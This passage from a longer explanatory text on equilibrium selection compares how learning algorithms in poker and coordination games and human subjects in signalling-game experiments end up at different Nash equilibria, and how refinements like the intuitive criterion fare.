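Ganzfried notes that neither regret minimisation nor fictitious play, in which players respond to their opponents' average past play, is guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in games with more than two players, though both may still do well in practice. In three-player Kuhn poker, earlier researchers used regret minimisation to find strategies from which no player could gain more than 0.0045 chips per hand by deviating. That is small, but about a fifth of what player 2 loses per hand in equilibrium.

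### Separate runs, different payoffs

When learners reach an equilibrium, their starting point may determine which one. In Aumann's game, each player gets 9 if both choose A and 7 if both choose B. Suppose two gradient learners start by choosing A with probabilities *p* and *q*. A pays the first learner 8*q* − 7 more than B, so *p* changes at that rate, and *q* changes at the rate 8*p* − 7. The sum *p* + *q* therefore rises if it starts above 7/4 and falls if it starts below. If all pairs of starting probabilities are equally likely, only one run in 32 ends with both choosing A.

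The same problem arises with actual solvers in three-player Kuhn poker. Ganzfried's new algorithm, which turns the equilibrium conditions into an optimisation problem, solved a reduced version of the game in 2.47 seconds, while Gambit's logit program took 43 seconds.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ganzfried's algorithm** | −0.0208 | −0.0208 | 0.0417 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
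| **Gambit's logit program** | −0.0276 | −0.0208 | 0.0484 | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both results are equilibria for practical purposes, but player 1 loses about seven more chips per thousand hands in the second. In the formula from Szafron and colleagues, where β measures how often player 2 bets with a weak card, the first solution has β = 0 and the second has β of about 0.16. Ganzfried's solution also lies slightly outside their family of equilibria, because player 1 always folds the second-highest card to a bet from player 2 after player 3 has folded, instead of calling half the time. Player 2 never makes that bet, so the difference does not affect payoffs.

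Standard measures of success do not reveal such differences. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies zero-sum games with several players, measures the quality of an equilibrium by how much players could gain from deviating alone. That gain is zero in every Nash equilibrium, whether player 1 earns 11 or 4. To tell whether runs have reached different equilibria, researchers also have to report each player's payoff.

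### Steering learners towards a chosen equilibrium

If the equilibrium that learning reaches depends on the algorithm and its settings, a designer may be able to choose it. The clearest evidence comes from two-player zero-sum games, where researchers can compare equilibria that all have the same payoffs. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several algorithms on six small games. The choice of algorithm determined the equilibrium reached, and the random seed made no difference.

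One of them was regularised self-play, which penalises a strategy for differing from a reference strategy and periodically resets the reference to the current strategy. If the first reference is uniformly random, it tends to select the equilibrium with the most randomness. In Kuhn poker, its strategy bet with the Jack 18 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for CFR+, a fast version of regret minimisation. The two strategies do about equally well against perfect play. Against an opponent who calls every bet, the earlier formula implies that the self-play strategy gains about 0.03 per hand and the CFR+ strategy loses about 0.02.

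Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, then used the reference policy to select which equilibrium the learner reached. Starting the reference at a chosen equilibrium led the learner there, with an average error of 0.007 in the probability that distinguishes the equilibria. The result depended on the reference, not on the learner's own starting strategy. In one game, though, aiming for a probability of 0.32 led to an equilibrium at about 0.19. The method also needed small enough steps, because with larger ones some runs appeared to converge but ended at scattered equilibria.

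The reference has much the same role as the prior in the tracing procedure. In the three-component game, a small change in the prior determined whether player 1 earned 11 or 4. Changing the reference could plausibly affect payoffs too in games that are not zero-sum, but Leal's experiments do not test this.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues developed another approach, in which each learner anticipates how the other will learn. In Aumann's game, if the first learner raises *p*, A becomes more attractive to the second, who then raises *q*, and this benefits the first. Each unit of *q* is worth 8*p* + 1 to the first learner, and each unit of *p* adds 8 to the rate at which *q* changes. If each learner expects the other's next step to be 1/24 of its current rate of change, the first changes *p* at the rate 8*q* − 7 + (8*p* + 1)/3, and the second does the same with *p* and *q* exchanged.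 The threshold for *p* + *q* drops from 7/4 to 5/4, so 9 in 32 random starts lead to the better equilibrium, up from 1 in 32.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on neural networks. Four of its five environments are cooperative tasks, including one in which a speaker knows the target but only a listener can move to it. For each of 25 seeds, all the learning rules start from the same network weights, so differences in final payoff aren't due to the starting weights. Each rule's score is the number of its runs that end above a set payoff.

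## What people play in experiments

The equilibrium people reach can depend on how they start, as it can for learning algorithms. Economists test this by having subjects, usually students, play a game for money over many rounds. They re-pair the subjects at random before each round so that they learn how others tend to play without getting to know one partner.

### Education and the intuitive criterion

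Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt published a test of the intuitive criterion in 1992. *Equilibrium and Equilibration in Signalling Game Experiments* (Suehiro 2007), a review in Japanese, describes it in detail. The game resembles the beer–quiche game. A worker has high ability with probability 2/3 and low ability otherwise. He decides whether to get an education, and an employer who sees only that decision gives him a manager's job or a simple job. In the version called game 1, the worker's payoffs are as follows.

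| | No education, manager | No education, simple job | Education, manager | Education, simple job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low ability** | 140 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| **High ability** | 120 | 20 | 140 | 60 |

The employer gets 125 for making a high-ability worker a manager or giving a low-ability worker the simple job, and 75 otherwise. In one equilibrium all workers get an education, and in the other none do. In both, the employer makes them all managers and would give the simple job to any worker who chose differently. The intuitive criterion rules out the equilibrium without education, because only a high-ability worker could gain by getting one.

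Subjects played game 1 in two sessions of eight rounds. In the first four rounds, all 40 high-ability workers and 5 of the 24 low-ability workers chose education. Employers soon treated education as a sign of ability and made 44 of these 45 workers managers. More low-ability workers then chose education, and play settled on the equilibrium that the criterion accepts.

Brandts and Holt then changed the payoffs without changing the two equilibria or which one the criterion selects. In game 3R, each type of worker with the level of education he prefers gets 190 as a manager but 10 in the simple job. He gets 160 as a manager with the other level. A low-ability worker who gets an education still earns 100 in the simple job. The employer gets 175 for the right decision and 75 for the wrong one.

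Two groups of 12 subjects played this game for 12 rounds, and the early pattern was reversed. In the first six rounds, 31 of the 51 high-ability workers chose no education, while 11 of the 21 low-ability workers chose education. Employers gave most uneducated workers the manager's job, and low-ability workers switched to no education. In the last six rounds, 49 of 72 plays (68 per cent) were at the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects.

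Suehiro explains both results by assuming that workers begin by thinking the two jobs are equally likely. In game 1, a high-ability worker then expects 100 with education and 70 without it, while a low-ability worker expects 60 with education and 100 without it. In game 3R, a low-ability worker expects 130 with education and 100 without it, while a high-ability worker does better without it. Employers learn which choice high-ability workers make, and low-ability workers copy that choice.

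Brandts and Holt concluded that a theory of equilibrium selection "should be based on properties of the adjustment process". Their follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), also studied games with two Nash equilibria of which only one is sequential. There too, payoff changes that left the equilibria in place altered how play developed and which equilibrium it favoured. *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games* (Anderson and Camerer, 2000) fitted learning models to Brandts and Holt's data. The explanation based on naive initial beliefs predicted which way subjects switched but not how fast. A model that also gave weight to the payoffs subjects had received from their past choices predicted the speed much better.

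### Six refinements, six games

*An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990) tests a series of increasingly strict refinements, each in a separate game, because a refinement might work in some games and fail in others. In every game, a sender of one of two equally likely types chooses one of three messages, and a receiver chooses one of three actions. Each game has two equilibria, only one of which passes the refinement being tested. Within each equilibrium, both types send the same message.

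Three of the tests concern which type the receiver should suspect after an unexpected message. Under divinity, she must not lower the relative probability of a type that would gain from the message in more cases than the other type would. Under universal divinity, she must be certain that the message came from that type. The "never a weak best response" test rules out a type if, whenever that type would be indifferent about sending the message, the other type would strictly gain from sending it.

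The researchers held 13 sessions with students from three American universities and staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Six subjects at a time played most games for ten rounds. The table shows results for rounds 6 to 10. The payoffs are for the type 1 sender, the type 2 sender and the receiver, whose payoff is averaged over the two types.

| Game and test | Payoffs if it passes | Payoffs if it fails | Play at passing equilibrium | Play at failing equilibrium | Other play |
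|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3: sequential equilibrium** | 3, 2, 1.5 | 2, 1, 3 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| **4: intuitive criterion** | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3 | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| **5: divinity** | 2, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| **6: universal divinity** | 2, 2, 4.5 | 3, 3, 3.5 | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| **7: never a weak best response** | 1, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| **8: strategic stability** | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 5 | 56% | 6% | 38% |

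The refinements are nested, so an equilibrium that passes one test also passes all the weaker ones. This may be why subjects seem to follow the weaker refinements and ignore most of the stronger ones. In game 5, both equilibria satisfy the intuitive criterion, but nearly half of the plays were at neither. Strategic stability selects the "passing" equilibrium in all six games, and subjects played it between 20 and 73 per cent of the time.

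The senders' own payoffs explain part of the variation. In games 3 and 8, both types of sender earn more in the equilibrium that passes the refinement, so its popularity is weak evidence that the refinement predicts play. Game 4 is a better test because type 1 senders would earn more in the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion rejects. Even so, half of them and 90 per cent of type 2 senders sent the message from the equilibrium that it accepts.

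Banks and colleagues found that senders tended to choose the message sent in the equilibrium that was better for their own type. When the types preferred different equilibria, they often sent different messages, although they do not do so in any equilibrium of these games. Receivers mostly gave the equilibrium response to whatever message they saw, and rarely chose a dominated action.

Playing more rounds did not always lead subjects to the equilibrium that passes the refinement. In one 20-round session, every play of game 4 in the last ten rounds was at the equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion. In another session, 23 per cent of the late plays of game 6 were at the equilibrium that passes universal divinity and 47 per cent were at the other equilibrium. Each of these sessions had only six subjects. Banks and colleagues concluded that no refinement predicts well in every game.

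Cadsby, Frank and Maksimovic tested the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion in *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* (1998), where firms knew their own value and could burn money to signal it to investors. The criterion often failed to predict play when the equilibrium it rejected was better for everyone. Which equilibrium emerged seemed to depend on how much a high-value firm could gain by deviating to reveal its value.

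### Prices that keep a rival out

Convergence took much longer in a game with more choices, which Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997) studied in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*. An established firm has high or low production costs with equal probability. It chooses one of seven prices, from 1 (the highest) to 7 (the lowest), and a rival who sees only the price decides whether to enter the market. Suehiro gives the firm's payoffs.

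| Price | High cost, rival enters | High cost, rival stays out | Low cost, rival enters | Low cost, rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 150 | 426 | 250 | 542 |
| **2** | 168 | 444 | 276 | 568 |
| **3** | 150 | 426 | 330 | 606 |
| **4** | 132 | 408 | 352 | 628 |
| **5** | 56 | 182 | 334 | 610 |
| **6** | −188 | −38 | 316 | 592 |
| **7** | −292 | −126 | 213 | 486 |

The rival gets 250 by staying out. Entering pays 300 against a high-cost firm and 74 against a low-cost one, an average of 187, so a rival who learns nothing from the price stays out. In equilibrium, both types of firm can pool on any price from 1 to 5, or they can separate, with high-cost firms choosing 2 and low-cost firms choosing 6 or 7. Three of these seven equilibria satisfy the intuitive criterion: pooling on 4, pooling on 5, and separating with 2 and 6.

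Two groups of 12 subjects played 36 rounds each, and 12 of them returned for another 36. At first, firms tended to choose the price that would be best if it didn't affect entry, which is 2 with high costs and 4 with low costs. Rivals entered much more often after a 2 than after a 4. High-cost firms gradually moved to 4, giving up 36 to avoid a loss of 276. But in the last 12 rounds of the first two sessions, they chose 4 only 50 and 44 per cent of the time. That share rose above two thirds only among the returning subjects, after about 48 rounds in total.

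In another treatment, the researchers changed the rival's payoffs so that pooling no longer kept rivals out. High-cost firms again moved towards 4, rivals responded by entering, and low-cost firms then cut their price by choosing 6 to set themselves apart. In the last 12 of 72 rounds, low-cost firms chose 6 in 81 per cent of cases, but high-cost firms had gone back to 2 in only half. Cooper, Garvin and Kagel conclude that players are short-sighted and adapt to past play, which determines whether they reach a pooling or a separating equilibrium when both exist.

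Price 6 can prove that a firm has low costs because a high-cost firm would lose money by choosing it, even with no rival. *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (1997), a companion paper by the same researchers, varied how easily rivals could see this. High-cost firms never chose such prices in any case, so neither the intuitive criterion nor a model of pure learning from experience predicts any effect. Yet separation was more likely, and low prices appeared sooner, when rivals could see this more easily. *Learning in Entry Limit Pricing Games* (2008) reports that a learning model fits the main patterns if it assumes that some players recognise dominated strategies and work out the consequences.

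People do not always need dozens of rounds to reach an equilibrium. Suehiro contrasts these results with a game by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund, in which one player sees the value of a public project and decides whether to contribute before the other does. Each player has only two moves, and the game has a single equilibrium. Four groups of 12 subjects played it for 18 rounds, and most choices fitted the equilibrium from the first round.

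### Giving up a sure payoff

In the earlier entry game, player 1 gives up a sure 2 by entering, so player 2 can infer that he is aiming for the equilibrium that pays him 3. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) tested this inference in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*. In their game, two players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria, and one of them can take a sure payoff instead of playing.

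Play was consistent with forward induction when the sure payoff was high enough to make one of that player's moves pointless. The researchers then ran a control treatment in which the sure payoff was too low to do this. In the entry game, this would be like reducing the 2 to 1/2. Player 1 would then enter whichever equilibrium he expected, so his entry would not reveal which one that was. But the low sure payoff affected play in the same way as the high one, as Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) explain in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues therefore found only limited support for forward induction. Offering the option to just one player set him apart, which may have been enough to make his preferred equilibrium a focal point.

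Brandts and colleagues found a similar effect in a market with room for one firm. Each firm gets 60 if it stays out, 120 if it is alone in the market and 0 if both are in. In one version, the incumbent can pay half of the cost of competing in advance, which leaves it with 30 if it stays out. Paying early makes sense only for a firm that means to compete, so forward induction predicts that the incumbent will pay early and win the market. In another version, the entrant sees whether the incumbent has paid and can then do the same. The entrant now sends the last signal, so forward induction favours the entrant.

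The experiment had 36 subjects in the first version and 72 in the second. They played 25 rounds in groups of six, with new random pairs and roles each time. In the first version, incumbents won the market 69 per cent of the time and entrants 8 per cent. Incumbents won it 56 per cent of the time even when they had not paid early. In the second version, incumbents won it 45 per cent of the time and entrants 15 per cent. Both firms competed in 27 per cent of cases and neither did in the rest. Brandts and colleagues suggest that many subjects believed that whoever moves first has the advantage.

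Incumbents responded to the signal, but too weakly to make it worth sending. They competed 72 per cent of the time if neither firm had paid early, and 51 per cent if only the entrant had. Against the opponents they faced, entrants earned 60 by never paying early and staying out, and at most 59 on average from any plan that involved paying early. Experience therefore gave entrants no reason to adopt the forward-induction strategy. The design may also have weakened the signal, because subjects had to state a plan for every case instead of reacting to a move they had just seen.

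Balkenborg and Nagel (2016) tested forward induction against risk dominance in a game where one player can take an outside option. In this game, backward induction based on the risk-dominant equilibrium of the remaining game predicts a different outcome from strategic stability. The risk-dominant solution, which Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects, fitted the data much better. Fairness and learning from naive initial beliefs are possible alternative explanations, though Balkenborg and Nagel note that such learning does not explain the results of closely related experiments.

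### What subjects never get to see

Players may keep false beliefs about moves they avoid, even after long experience. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) tested this in a game with only one Nash equilibrium. A sender is "Red" or "Blue" with equal probability and chooses In or Out. The receiver responds only to In, without seeing the colour. Red senders always do better with In. Blue senders do better with In only if the receiver gives the favourable response more than 10 times in 13. She should do so if all Red senders choose In, so in equilibrium both types choose In.

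In the experiment, 604 students played 120 rounds with random partners, knowing their own payoffs but not those of the other role. Some senders drew a new colour each round, while others kept one colour throughout. By the end, receivers gave the favourable response more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet about half of the permanently Blue senders had settled on Out, compared with slightly over 30 per cent of Blue choices when colours changed. A permanently Blue sender who stays out never sees how receivers respond to In, while a sender whose colour changes sees this whenever he is Red. Some of those who chose Out despite having seen the responses may have disliked risk.

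The outcome among permanently Blue senders is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs have to be correct only about what they observe. A wrong belief about something they don't observe can last indefinitely, so a longer experiment would not necessarily lead to a Nash equilibrium.

Suehiro raises a different problem with using these experiments to judge refinements. In the first six rounds of game 3R, employers saw 31 educated workers, 11 of whom had low ability. In the last six rounds they saw 16 more, nine of whom had low ability. Employers may have been relying on this record when they gave educated workers the simple job. But the intuitive criterion is about players who already share an equilibrium and have to interpret a move that none of them expects. Game 3R shows that the criterion can fail to predict how inexperienced players end up playing. An experimenter who wanted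 to test whether the equilibrium it rejects would last would have to start with players who were already used to that equilibrium, and wait for a high-ability worker to try education.
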